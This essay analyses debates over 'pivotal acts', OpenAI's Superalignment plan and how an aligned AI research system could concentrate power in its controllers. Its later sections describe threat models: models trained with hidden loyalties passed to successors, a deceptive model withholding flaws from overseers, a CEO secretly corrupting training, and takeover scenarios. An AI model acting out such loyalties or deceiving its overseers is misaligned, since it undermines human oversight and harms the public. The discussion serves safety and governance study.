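"Free energy" is a metaphor for unused opportunities. If no other advanced AI existed, a rogue system might quickly earn a fortune in the financial markets and take over millions of badly protected computers. It would gain much less if aligned systems were already trading in those markets and had secured the computers. Christiano adds that looking for a single decisive act leads to unrealistic stories about the future and about what laboratories should do.

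Many of Yudkowsky's examples require a laboratory to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which it then uses for something fairly limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers. In his sixth disagreement, Christiano objects that the same hard power would let the laboratory "arbitrarily dictate a new world order". He thinks existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He argues that preferring this route to ordinary political influence would require extreme confidence about the details of politics, especially since Yudkowsky himself thinks building such an AI would very probably destroy the world. Christiano allows that someone who knows much more about government than he does might have grounds for that confidence, but he sees no sign that Yudkowsky has them.

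He concedes that restricting computers through ordinary politics would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives survival. He also thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world covertly, how strongly and effectively governments would respond, and how "toxic" such a plan is.

This objection would apply even to a laboratory with excellent intentions. Soares had promised restraint, but states have to judge a threat by what its holder could do, so a government that watched a company acquire the means to overrule it would have little reason to rely on the company's promise. The objection would apply however the laboratory gained a decisive advantage, including through research.

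Of the two critics, Christiano proposes alignment research as an alternative, while Critch mainly proposes evidence and regulation. Christiano's reasons for expecting research to help are technical. He thinks AI will contribute useful ideas to alignment before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, and that by the time it can double the pace of AI research overall, it can also greatly speed up alignment research. He rejects Yudkowsky's claim that humans could not check the results, since in almost every field verifying work is much easier than producing it. None of these reasons concerns coercion. When he objects to coercive power, he names "more traditional policy influence" as the alternative. Research is one item on his 2022 list, but it became the main task in Jan Leike's plan at OpenAI.

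The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, who later reviewed Christiano's essay, shared some of his dislike for talk of pivotal acts. She thought the term carried too many assumptions and tended to draw people into unproductive political arguments. She preferred to speak of an "AI defense system" against unaligned AI. As with a pivotal act, some aligned AI must be capable enough to protect the world, but her term leaves open whether the protection comes from one act or many, and who owns the system. Yudkowsky's political questions about the emitters would apply to it too.

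### The DeepMind team's disagreement

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, published in August 2022, collects anonymous comments from eight team members on the arguments in *AGI Ruin*. They spoke for themselves and not for DeepMind as a whole. The need for a pivotal act was among the points they disputed most. They agreed that something must end the period in which anyone might build a lethal AI, but did not accept that this had to be "a discrete unilateral action by a small number of actors".

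A reader then asked whether their disagreement was epistemic or normative. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist on the team that had published the post, replied that it was primarily epistemic, because most of the team thought such an act was unlikely to be necessary. She added, "We also disagree on a normative level with the pivotal act framing", and cited Critch's April post as an example of the reasons.

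Krakovna's use of "normative" differs from the normative sense of legitimacy. The reader had explained the word with examples such as companies racing to build powerful AI, someone accidentally creating a misaligned one, and public opinion. Critch's post is also mostly about the damage that intending a pivotal act would do. The team may have held that a laboratory has no right to shut down its rivals, but Krakovna's reply does not establish that it did.

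One anonymous member of the team came closer to an argument about rights. This person thought a tiny group would want to build an extremely ambitious and dangerous AGI, while the vast majority of people would prefer many limited systems that still produced a lot of wealth. People representing that majority would then have to stop the group, which is nearly the opposite of the pivotal-act story, where a tiny group is responsible for saving the world. The member thought AGI would be better used to get people to adopt stronger restrictions, explain the risks, devise better regulation or advance alignment ahead of other AI research.

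Both the majority's wishes and representation matter in this argument, which brings it close to the tests of consent and authorisation. But the evidence is thin, because the member inferred what the public would want from an impression that few people liked the idea of AI having a major influence on society. The member also did not explain how anyone would choose the representatives. Another team member thought that cooperation among Western laboratories alone might be enough, which would leave most of the world's population out of the decision.

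The team also did not control what DeepMind would do with a powerful system. When asked about the team's influence inside the company, Krakovna said the team could make recommendations about projects but could not shut them down.

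## Why laboratories chose to automate alignment research, 2022 to 2024

Between 2022 and 2024, OpenAI made automated research the centre of its plan for aligning AI much smarter than people. The plan did not involve attacking anybody's computers, but that alone does not show whether OpenAI chose it partly for that reason. Better evidence would be the reasons OpenAI gave when it adopted the plan, or any answer it gave when asked about such attacks.

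For OpenAI, the nearest equivalents are a few technical posts and two long interviews with Jan Leike, who led its alignment team. Almost all of this evidence concerns OpenAI. DeepMind and Anthropic were working on similar techniques, but Leike said in a 2023 podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that he did not think other laboratories had put the same emphasis on aligning an automated researcher.

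### Too few researchers

Leike proposed the plan in a blog post in March 2022. He reasoned that humans can solve only a tiny fraction of the problems that exist, and that a permanent solution to alignment may be beyond them. He suggested aiming instead for a "minimal viable product", an AI aligned just well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones.

His most practical reason was that the field had more promising projects than researchers to pursue them. An organisation that automated the work could make progress by adding chips instead of waiting for recruits. He also thought it was easier to recognise a good idea than to have one, so a model that produced a million proposals might be very useful to a researcher even if nearly all of them were bad. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things at once.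 It also would not need access to the open internet.

Leike did not mention pivotal acts, rival developers or anyone's right to decide in his post. It came out a month before Critch's critique of pivotal acts, so Critch's arguments cannot have prompted it. MIRI's conversations about melting GPUs were already public, and Leike may have read them, but he did not argue against them.

Leike discussed a danger in his plan. Most work on alignment experiments resembles other machine learning research, so a system that could do alignment experiments could probably speed up that research too. He answered that developers would automate machine learning research anyway. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a critique of the proposal, calls this response confusing and predicts that product incentives will push companies to use such tools "for speeding up everything". Leike gave a fuller answer in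 the AXRP interview. Far more people work on making AI capable than on aligning it, so he thought the smaller group would gain more if automation helped both equally.

Whether automation would increase alignment's share of research depends on how a company divides its chips. Suppose it employs ten people to improve its AI for every one who works on alignment, and then automates both jobs. The ratio falls to four to one if alignment gets a fifth of the company's research chips, and rises to 49 to one if it gets a fiftieth. Automation would remove the limit set by the shortage of researchers, but management would then decide the size of the alignment effort.

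OpenAI adopted the idea that August. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Leike and two colleagues, described training AI with human feedback, then training it to help humans evaluate other AI, and finally training it to do alignment research. As early evidence that the second step could work, they reported that human evaluators found 50 per cent more flaws on average in a model's summaries when the model wrote criticisms of them. A summary is much easier to check than a new theory of alignment, however. Leike and his colleagues also conceded that the least capable system able to help with alignment might already be too dangerous to use.

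OpenAI's researchers also wrote that the political problem of "deciding to whom these systems should be aligned" was important to the company's mission, but that they would not discuss it there. So by August 2022 they knew that the plan left open who would direct the AI, and they did not claim that it had any advantage in this respect.

### The Superalignment plan

OpenAI turned the idea into a large project in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. The team aimed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years.

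The automated researcher would first help to align a slightly more capable successor, which would then help to align the next. Leike told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had no idea how to align a vastly smarter system, and that perhaps nobody alive could work it out, but he thought aligning the next model was a much easier problem. He expected automation to proceed task by task, with people concentrating on whatever the machines still did badly. If machines did 99.9 per cent of the work, the same number of people could produce about a thousand times as much research.

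A deceptive system might recommend methods that would give it or its successors more power. Leike wanted to measure how well people could catch such a system. In one test, the team would train one model to tell sound code from code with a deliberate fault, then ask a second model, built from the same base, to criticise the code. If the first could detect faults that the second did not mention, people who relied on the criticisms would miss information that the system could have provided. The team also planned to train deceptive models with harmless goals, such as running a command that did nothing, to find out whether its methods would expose them.

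Leike told AXRP that he put the chance of some version of the plan aligning superintelligence at 85 per cent, up from 60 per cent a year earlier. He explained that language models already contained a lot of information about human values, that training on human feedback had worked better than he expected, and that researchers could now measure their progress. He also thought it would be acceptable for an automated researcher to be inefficient. It only has to be useful to the laboratory that runs it, whereas a chatbot that is safer but less capable may lose customers to a competitor's.

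All these reasons concern whether the plan would work. So does the reason he gave when 80,000 Hours asked about a very rapid improvement in AI. He called automated research probably the best plan he knew for that case, because only machines could keep up with AI that was improving so quickly.

### What to do about other developers

A pivotal act is meant to deal with developers who ignore others' safety research. OpenAI's answer to that problem was to share its methods. In 2022 it promised to publish alignment research when doing so was safe, because it wanted every developer to use the best techniques. It also promised to give outside alignment researchers access to any model that proved useful for their work. In 2023 it added that helping to align other companies' models was an important part of its alignment team's job.

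Publishing an alignment method is a real alternative to force because rivals can ignore it, but they can do so even when that is reckless. Leike acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that aligning OpenAI's models would not stop somebody else from building an unaligned one, and he listed this among the problems that remained for others to solve.

Later in the same interview, Leike explained why he would not rely on getting everyone to stop. If OpenAI stopped training more capable models, its competitors could carry on. If the five leading laboratories all promised to stop, new companies would appear. Chips would keep getting cheaper and more powerful, so the chip makers would have to agree too, and so would the firms developing chip-making machines. Leike thought humanity might manage this if the danger became frightening enough, but he did not want to assume that it would. He wanted to solve alignment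 in time even without a delay.

This passage is the closest Leike came to comparing research with stopping other developers. He objected that stopping them by agreement would be hard. He did not say that stopping them would be wrong, and he never mentioned doing it by force.

Yudkowsky was similarly pessimistic about coordination but reached the opposite conclusion, because he thought an AI able to do alignment research would be too dangerous and its work too hard to check. Leike thought people could check the work with help from other AI. Someone who agreed with Yudkowsky about the danger and the difficulty of checking would have had little reason to choose automated research, however much they disliked coercion.

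If the team failed to solve alignment while AI kept improving, Leike proposed bringing the leading laboratories together and perhaps slowing down. He also told 80,000 Hours that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, to help make such decisions. He thought rules against truly dangerous ways of building AI would have to apply in every country. Enforcing those rules would mean coercing developers who disagreed, so he accepted some coercion, but he assumed that governments would do it.

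### Who should decide

Many listeners asked 80,000 Hours what gave OpenAI the right to develop AGI without democratic input. Leike called it an excellent question. He agreed that humanity should have a say in how models behave and whether companies deploy them, but added, "This is not what the Superalignment team does". He said that if Congress decided the research had to stop, companies would have to follow the law.

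He could have replied that his team's plan forced nothing on anyone, or that the alternatives were worse in that respect. He said neither, and because the interviewer had raised legitimacy, the omission is somewhat better evidence about his motives than a technical post's silence on the subject. But this was one unprepared answer, and the question was about OpenAI's right to build AGI at all, not about what the company should do with an aligned system.

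When discussing AI's values earlier in the conversation, he said that AI should follow some notion of democratic values and "not something that tech companies decide unilaterally". In the AXRP interview, he described his team's job as aligning one AI system to one set of human values. He hoped other people would work on the separate problems of choosing the values and designing a "fair and legitimate process" for drawing them from society.

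Leike had proposed such a process in March 2023, in a post about importing society's values. Small groups of ordinary people would discuss how an AI should behave in difficult cases, and a language model trained on their discussions would simulate similar ones about many more cases. Citizens' assemblies already work on a related principle, with a few dozen people deliberating on behalf of everyone else.

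Leike's proposal shows that he cared about authorisation well before anyone challenged him on it. But it would apply just as well to an AI that had carried out a pivotal act and needed instructions about what to do next. Soares, who defended unilateral action, also wanted a wider process to settle humanity's long-term future. We can therefore learn little from Leike's proposal about why he preferred research. The proposal also would not authorise whoever controlled the AI. A citizens' assembly might decide how a model should discuss abortion while OpenAI's executives decided which research the model did and who could use it.

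### Fear of a single controller

For years before Leike joined OpenAI in 2021, people there had worried about one actor controlling AGI. In September 2017, Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, warned Elon Musk by email that the corporate structure they were negotiating could give him absolute control over AGI. Musk was then one of OpenAI's main backers. They wrote that OpenAI's goal included avoiding an "AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create one. The emails became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

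The emails were private, so they are better evidence of what the founders feared than a public statement would be. Sutskever later co-led Superalignment, so one of the people who chose automated research had long worried about domination. In 2017, however, he and Brockman were arguing about who should own and run OpenAI, and their remedy was a different corporate structure. They did not compare research with force in the emails, and their objection would also have applied to an automated researcher under one person's control.

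The OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, is more relevant to the treatment of rivals. In it, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project sharing its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A company with that policy would join the leader instead of trying to sabotage it. But the promise doesn't cover a leader that OpenAI considers reckless, which is the case pivotal acts are meant for, and it doesn't commit OpenAI to anything if OpenAI is ahead. The clause is evidence that OpenAI favored cooperation among careful developers four years before Leike's post.

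*Governance of superintelligence*, which Sutskever and Brockman published with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in May 2023, is the most relevant of these documents because it appeared less than two months before the Superalignment announcement. It proposed coordination among the leading developers, an international agency to inspect the most powerful systems, and public decisions about the limits on AI. It also said that the world needed the technical ability to make superintelligence safe. The document argued that trying to prevent superintelligence would be risky and difficult, that it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work.

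The remark about surveillance could express a dislike of coercion as well as doubts about whether a ban would work. Even so, it rejected a permanent halt, not a limited act by one laboratory, and the agency OpenAI's leaders wanted would have restricted other developers. In July, OpenAI likewise treated governance and alignment as separate, listing both new institutions and technical research as things the world needed. If the company's leaders had thought research removed the political problem, they would have had less reason to ask for the institutions.

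### The pledge and the end of the team

In the Superalignment announcement, OpenAI also promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, a commitment outsiders could try to hold it to. Leike told 80,000 Hours that the secured compute included all that OpenAI could use at that time or had ordered, and that the 20% was for the problem as a whole, not only for his team. *AISN #14*, a newsletter issue on the announcement, shortened the promise to 20% of OpenAI's compute.

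OpenAI promised alignment research a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, which could become a much smaller share as its total compute grew. If the company had 100 units at that date and doubled its total every year, it would have 800 in July 2026, and the promised 20 units would be only 2.5 per cent of the total. OpenAI also did not explain whether it meant a fifth of its 2023 chips running for four years or a fixed budget spread over that time, which could provide much less compute in any one year.

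Leike saw the commitment as a sign that OpenAI took the problem seriously, and told 80,000 Hours that "nobody forced them to" make it. But a voluntary commitment was also weak, because OpenAI could not be made to keep it. When asked on AXRP what would happen if the team missed its four-year goal, Leike said it would have to tell the public, and that "we are accountable to that goal". This meets only part of Buchanan and Keohane's standard of accountability, because the public might learn that the team had failed but could not penalize or replace anyone.

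He did recognise the pressure his employer might face. In the same interview he imagined a system that would earn a billion dollars a week, which most people thought was probably safe but a few experts still worried about. The company might delay its release for a week, then another, but each delay would be harder to defend. He proposed getting better at measuring alignment, to leave less room for doubt. He also wanted independent auditors, because people easily convince themselves of what they have an incentive to believe.

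He told 80,000 Hours that the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent had the final decision on any release and could refuse one whatever the commercial arguments. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. He returned within days, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. The dispute showed how difficult it was for the board to enforce a decision that the staff and investors opposed, although it was not over a particular release.

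Leike and Sutskever resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team that week, moving its remaining members to other research groups. The team had lasted less than eleven months of its planned four years. Leike wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had taken second place to products. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received anything close to the promised 20 per cent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he kept working on automating alignment research.

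Unnamed sources and a departing manager are imperfect evidence. The pledge was also so loosely worded that OpenAI could have argued it still had three years to honour it. But outsiders had no published figures with which to check either account. The people who wanted the compute could ask for it, complain or resign, but they could not make OpenAI provide it. On the procedural account of arbitrary power, a promise they could not enforce did not limit OpenAI's power. OpenAI therefore failed the accountability test over a decision about its own research, even though it had not coerced any rival.

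### How strong the evidence on motive is

There is strong evidence that OpenAI chose automated research for technical and practical reasons. Leike gave the same reasons in technical posts and long interviews in 2022 and 2023, and they are enough to explain the choice even if OpenAI had no wish to avoid coercion.

The evidence that such a wish contributed is weak and at best circumstantial. Sutskever had feared an AGI dictatorship, the Charter favoured helping a careful rival, and Leike wanted society to choose the values that AI follows, but none of the three connected these concerns to the choice of research. Leike's remarks on stopping other developers do bear on that choice, but he objected that coordination was hard, not that coercion was wrong.

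This does not prove that the motive was absent. OpenAI wrote its technical posts partly to attract researchers, and a company that had considered attacking its competitors would be unlikely to announce it. OpenAI may also never have seriously considered a pivotal act, in which case it did not choose research over one. Companies do not normally plan to destroy each other's property, and Critch's impression in 2022 was that the leading laboratories did not hold the pivotal-act philosophy. There is too little evidence about DeepMind and Anthropic to support even a weak finding. A few DeepMind staff gave their views, but they spoke only for themselves.

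Critch's and Christiano's objections are good evidence that concerns about coercive power led both of them to oppose unilateral pivotal acts. There is much less evidence that these concerns led either of them to favour automated research, since Critch mainly proposed regulation and Christiano's reasons for favouring research were technical, like Leike's. A member of DeepMind's team came closest to connecting concerns about coercive power with automated research, in an anonymous comment that they wanted AGI to advance alignment instead of serving a tiny group's plan.

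A laboratory's motive matters because circumstances can change. If OpenAI had renounced force on principle, it would have had a reason to leave its rivals alone even once its research system could stop them. The reasons Leike gave in 2022 and 2023 for automating alignment research would apply equally to a company willing to use the system against a competitor later.

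## How an aligned research system gives power to its controller, 2024 to 2025

Suppose a laboratory carries out Leike's plan successfully. The research system does what the laboratory asks, each new model is as reliable as the one before, and no rival has lost any chips. Several writers argued in 2024 and 2025 that the laboratory's leaders could still end up with as much power over everyone else as a pivotal act would have given them. Their combined argument has four steps. An aligned system obeys its operators. It does the work of staff who might have refused an order or told a journalist about it. A few people decide who may use it. And it helps build its successors, so it can pass its loyalties on to them.

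### Whose orders it follows

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that a great deal would depend on "the values of one to 10 minds", meaning AI systems. He added that nobody can yet decide those values because nobody has solved alignment. Solving it would remove a danger, but it would also give whoever chose those values great power that nobody has today.

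Developers have reasons to build a system that obeys them rather than one that acts on good values of its own. A system that acts on its own values has to have the right ones from the start, because operators can't correct it the way they can correct an obedient system that misunderstands them. Most techniques for giving an AI good values would probably work at least as well for making it follow instructions. Chief executives are also unlikely to prefer a system that might overrule them.

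In 2024, some people working on AI safety concluded from this that research on controlling AI would also improve a tool for exercising power. They argued that rulers have always had to work through people who misunderstand, disagree and defect, and that AI that reliably follows instructions would free a government or company from those limits. One proposal was to publish safety methods less freely. Others objected that if well-meaning people stopped working on control, power might pass to the AI instead.

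Another worry at the time was how outsiders see people who work on AI risk. These people raise money, seek influence in governments and companies, and want to keep some research secret. They may have good reasons, but a selfish group would do the same things, so outsiders learn little from stated motives and tend to look at who gains. A laboratory that automates alignment research has the same problem. It will ask for more chips, tighter secrecy and restricted access to its best model, all of which a careful developer would need but an ambitious one would also want.

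A reader of the AI Futures Project suggested that it might be easier to build a system that served one person than one that served everybody, since a single person's preferences are simpler than an abstract system such as liberal democracy. The reply was that aligning a superintelligence to one person probably already includes the hard part of the technical problem. If so, once that part was solved, the people who held the system at that moment would have a fairly open choice of whom it served.

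### Fewer people who could refuse

Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the state and workers to keep the economy going. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe this dependence as a natural check on power and identify three ways advanced AI could weaken it, even in established democracies. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them, build systems with loyalties that nobody else knows about, or keep the most powerful systems to themselves. All three depend on AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025, and the risks from loyal systems also depend on governments and armies deploying them.

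One of their examples of refusal is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than do it. A third official carried out the order, but the refusals showed the country that something was badly wrong. Nixon left office within ten months.

AI companies depend on their staff. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, the employees' threat to leave helped to reverse the decision, because the company could hardly operate without them. They used their power to restore a chief executive, so there is no guarantee that staff will act as a check on one. But even workers in a weak position have some leverage while their employer needs someone to do the work. If a research system could have done the OpenAI employees' jobs, their threat would have meant little, whether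 they were supporting a chief executive or opposing one.

A simplified calculation shows how fast this dependence could shrink. Suppose research consists of equal tasks, machines do their share instantly and at no cost, and only the speed of the people doing the rest limits output. If 1,000 people did all the work before and machines now do a share *a* of it, the same people can produce 1/(1 − *a*) times as much, or 1,000 × (1 − *a*) people can produce what all 1,000 did before.

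The last column of the table gives the chance that somebody exposes serious wrongdoing if everyone on the reduced staff knows about it and each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it.

| Share of tasks automated | Output if all 1,000 stay | Staff needed for the old output | Chance that at least one of them reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × | 1,000 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 10 × | 100 | 63% |
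| 99% | 100 × | 10 | 10% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 × | 1 | 1% |

Real research is messier because machines need chips, and the remaining tasks, such as judging whether an experiment shows what it seems to show, may be the hardest to automate. Each person still doing those tasks would also have more power, since a sole remaining researcher could stop the work by refusing to do it, while one among a thousand could not. But management would presumably have chosen that person carefully, one person is easier to replace than a thousand, and full automation would leave no researchers who could refuse.

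A laboratory also gains less output from automation if it cuts staff. If a laboratory of 1,000 people automates 99.9 per cent of the work and keeps everyone, it has a thousand times the output and as many potential objectors as before. If it automates 99 per cent and keeps 100 people, it has ten times the output and a tenth of the potential objectors. Companies racing each other will want the output, which gives them a reason to keep people. Automation therefore lets leaders do without their staff, but whether they do depends on other pressures, especially secrecy.

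Training the system to refuse unlawful orders would only partly help. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company that replaces its senior engineers with AI trained to follow any legal instruction. Some of the engineers ask for further ethical constraints, but management successfully argues that these would reduce productivity. The AI will then carry out orders that are unethical but legal, possibly including one to give the next generation of systems a hidden loyalty.

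### Who may use it

A system that could do only alignment research would be of limited use for seizing power, but one that can automate alignment research can probably automate most AI research, as Leike conceded in 2022. Davidson and colleagues expect automated AI research to speed up AI progress in general, so AI systems might become skilled at weapons design, hacking, political strategy and persuasion at around the same time. They estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a system that matches a human expert, if the system used computation as efficiently as the brain does. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computation differ by a factor of 10,000.

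They also cite an estimate by Davidson that bears on how large a lead a laboratory would need. He puts a 40 per cent chance on software improvements alone producing three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated. A rival four months behind would then trail the leader by as much as ChatGPT was ahead of GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely stay on topic for a page. Bostrom's 2014 argument relied on a similarly short lead becoming decisive.

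The number of leading projects could also fall, as training costs rise or if a government merges the companies. The evidence is mixed. In a dataset of the models that were most expensive to train, four groups appear between 2000 and 2020 and more than twenty after that. Matching a given level of performance has also become much cheaper, and spies may steal technology that competitors cannot build. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge these points but think the pressures towards concentration are stronger. Whether they are right matters because several projects of similar strength could keep one another in check.

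They also expect access to narrow within each project. Ordinary employees can often use versions of a laboratory's newest models that have few safeguards, because their work requires it. Once AI does that work, the laboratory can restrict those versions, citing security, and an executive can claim an exemption for himself, citing productivity. When they wrote, nothing required a company to tell the public how capable its internal models were.

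In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo (2025) expects secrecy to be the default. He guesses that developers already announce new capabilities three to nine months after they first exist, and that leaders will want to lengthen this delay because they fear public anger, competitors and state intervention. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the most capable AI in the world was trustworthy. A similarly tiny group of company leaders and selected executive branch officials would read the reports, decide which warnings to take seriously, and decide whom the AI should side with if the government and the company disagreed.

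He thinks the most likely result is that these people end up with a misaligned system they believe to be aligned. If they did succeed, they would plausibly have unprecedented power. They might hand it over democratically, but they might also fear that doing so would put them on trial for their earlier reckless decisions, and ask their AI how to avoid a trial.

He expects the leaders of a secret project to inform the president whatever their intentions are. If an employee then exposed the project, a president who hadn't known about it might shut it down, but one who already knew would be more likely to call the employee a traitor. Approval from an elected president would therefore improve the project's authorisation but make it less accountable, because the person best placed to stop it would be helping to hide it.

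Kokotajlo had changed his mind in two ways before publishing this. He used to think openness would intensify the race between developers, but he came to believe that they were already racing about as hard as they could and that the Chinese government would find out anyway. He notes that the Manhattan Project kept its secrets from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He also used to think that the best protection against bad people seizing power with AI was for good people to build it first. Now he expects so much chaos that "even good guys will be tempted to abuse their power". His earlier view was similar to that of Soares, who had relied on the character of whoever solved alignment, and his new view directly challenges it. Kokotajlo says he is not confident about any of this.

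A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay doubted that openness would change much. Well-meaning developers might make the AI loyal to humanity, or make it loyal to themselves and then use it for humanity. The commenter considered these nearly the same, since the developers hold all the power either way. If they told the president, the power would pass to him. If they tried to set up a worldwide democratic process, the government might take it over, or the process might give bad results because nobody has a reliable way of combining the wishes of all humanity.

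The commenter is right that everyone else depends on the developers' goodwill at the moment of decision. Afterwards the two cases could differ. Developers who kept the AI loyal to themselves could change their minds at any time. If they instead gave it a loyalty they could not later revoke, they would have no more control over it than anyone else, but humanity would be living with their choice and might have no way to correct it.

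### How loyalties pass to later systems

Superalignment relied on each system helping to align a slightly more capable successor. The same process could pass on a hidden loyalty. Davidson and colleagues describe how a chief executive might tell an internal research system to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would then do the same to the next. Eventually ministries and armed forces would be using the company's secretly loyal products, which might seem reliable to everyone outside the company.

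Building a hidden loyalty to the controller into an AI system would have been very hard to do unnoticed in 2025. Researchers had trained models to hide their aims from users, but the deception was crude and easy to find, and the training took a lot of technical work by people who could have revealed it. Advanced AI could do that work without them. The first insertion would be the riskiest, because other models might detect and oppose it. After that, most of the systems able to detect further insertions would share the hidden loyalty.

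Detection of hidden loyalties would also improve. Testers can observe a model's behaviour across a huge range of inputs and study its internal workings. If a hidden loyalty required unusual training data, anyone with access to the data might find it. But outside auditors may be refused that access, and their own AI may be much weaker than the system they are checking. Whether a hidden loyalty succeeds therefore depends partly on how far ahead the leading company is, as with the other routes to power.

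An AI's loyalty to one person could begin openly. AI 2027, a detailed scenario from Kokotajlo's group, discusses a hypothetical AI whose written rules tell it to follow the company's chief executive. He could order it to make the next generation wholeheartedly and secretly obedient to him, which would probably not be illegal. The scenario compares this to an executive changing an organisation's hiring process to select loyalists, except that AI could be more consistently loyal than any person.

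### Two scenarios of who ends up in charge

Alex Kastner (2025) put these steps into a story, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, written with the AI Futures Project. It is a scenario, not a forecast, and Kastner calls it one of a few that seem about equally likely to him. The chief executive of a fictional company, OpenBrain, believes in a grand future for humanity and likes being in control. In the summer of 2027, he fears that the government will push him aside. He privately uses a model that refuses nothing and keeps no record to corrupt the training of the company's AI in his favour. A few employees give him the access he needs because they think they are helping to investigate spies.

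The government then does roughly what critics of AI companies would want. It creates an oversight committee, removes the chief executive's special access and puts company decisions to a vote. These changes come too late, because the AI the committee oversees already works for the chief executive. He ends up ruling without needing a coup, through a president who keeps the title. An observer who applied the tests of authorisation and accountability to the committee's formal rules would find a large improvement while the chief executive was gaining control of everything.

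The story depends on four strong assumptions: alignment succeeds, checking an AI's goals remains difficult, one company is well ahead, and its leader is hungry for power. The AI Futures Project acknowledges a tension between the first two, since it is unclear how anyone could give an AI the right goals without being able to tell what goals it has. The chief executive has the same problem, because a loyal AI would look the same from the outside as one that was using him until it could turn on him. He would have to be unreasonably confident to go ahead.

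Members of the group put the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator of the world through AI at between 2 and 20 per cent, assuming AI itself does not take over. These are guesses, and the tenfold range among colleagues suggests that they have little evidence. In a discussion of this scenario, one sceptic guessed, also with low confidence, that a loyal AI's subtle manipulation of politics could raise the odds of dictatorship at most tenfold, for example from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred.

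In the "slowdown" ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain's oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down after evidence that the company's best model is working against it. Researchers then use older models to develop safer ones. This automated alignment research goes about as well as its supporters could hope, and nobody secretly captures the AI. Meanwhile, the president uses emergency powers to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI chips from 20 to 50 per cent. As the committee's members realise how much power they will have, some start fantasising about taking over the world. The scenario's central question is then which humans an aligned AI will obey.

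Its answer is a committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. All of them must approve any change to the AI's rules, and every member can read the others' conversations with it. These measures protect the members from one another and are better than one man with a private model. But at most twenty people could refuse a change. The executives hold their seats because of the companies they ran. The president answers to voters, but only in a country with about 4 per cent of the world's population, and the rest of the world has no way to remove any member under this arrangement.

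*AI 202X*, another writer's variation on the scenario, reproduces a passage in which the committee talks with its AI. The members ask whether a system that balances everyone's interests should count all humans or just Americans, and whether there should be safeguards against the committee itself.

The slowdown ending comes with a warning that it is not a recommendation, and the AI Futures Project later called the extreme concentration of power in the committee "less-than-desirable". In 2026 the group instead proposed a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China, with several companies in several countries advancing slowly, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds that the plan aims to keep the whole transition reversible.

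### Whether this counts against research

None of the four steps requires the controller to interfere with anyone outside the laboratory, so the objection to them has to be about domination. Each step removes a limit on the controller's ability to interfere at will. Before these steps, staff could refuse, rivals could catch up, and auditors with equally good AI could find a hidden loyalty. A controller without these limits would dominate everyone else even if he used his power only to cure diseases.

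A supporter of automated research can answer that a pivotal act requires the same capacity and also uses it. A laboratory that can destroy every rival's chips already dominates its rivals, and destroying the chips adds interference to that domination. If the capacities really are equal, automated research is clearly more legitimate, because it involves the same domination and less interference.

They may not be equal, though. Yudkowsky wanted the least capable system that could do the job, with as few dangerous abilities as possible. A machine that could destroy chips and do little else would let its owner stop other people's AI projects, but not run a government. A research system that keeps producing more capable successors has no such limit, so its controller might come to dominate people far more widely. But a pivotal act leaves one actor in charge of AI by design, at least for a while,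 whereas research could leave several developers with systems of similar strength. The comparison depends heavily on the size of the lead. Research is better on both counts if rivals are close behind, but it might be worse on domination if the lead is as large as Davidson thinks possible.

Another answer is that misaligned AI would be worse than any human ruler. Most people would rather live under a dictator than die, and a dictator might be persuaded or succeeded by someone better. This is a good reason to want alignment research done but, by Simmons's distinction, not a reason to accept a particular controller. The risks of misaligned AI and dictatorship are also hard to separate. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting such a coup would probably make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power, since they would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people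 to supervise it.

AI 2027 points out that if AI can be aligned to a person, it could very likely be aligned to the rule of law instead. A research system could be generally obedient and still refuse to help anyone secretly change its successors' goals. Such refusals would replace some of those lost with the human staff, and might be more reliable. It is harder to say what the system should do when two authorities disagree about what is legal, or when its operators have given it false information about events. Davidson and colleagues worry that rules strict enough to prevent coups reliably might make AI much less useful for other things. The protection also depends on how well the power to rewrite the rules is limited.

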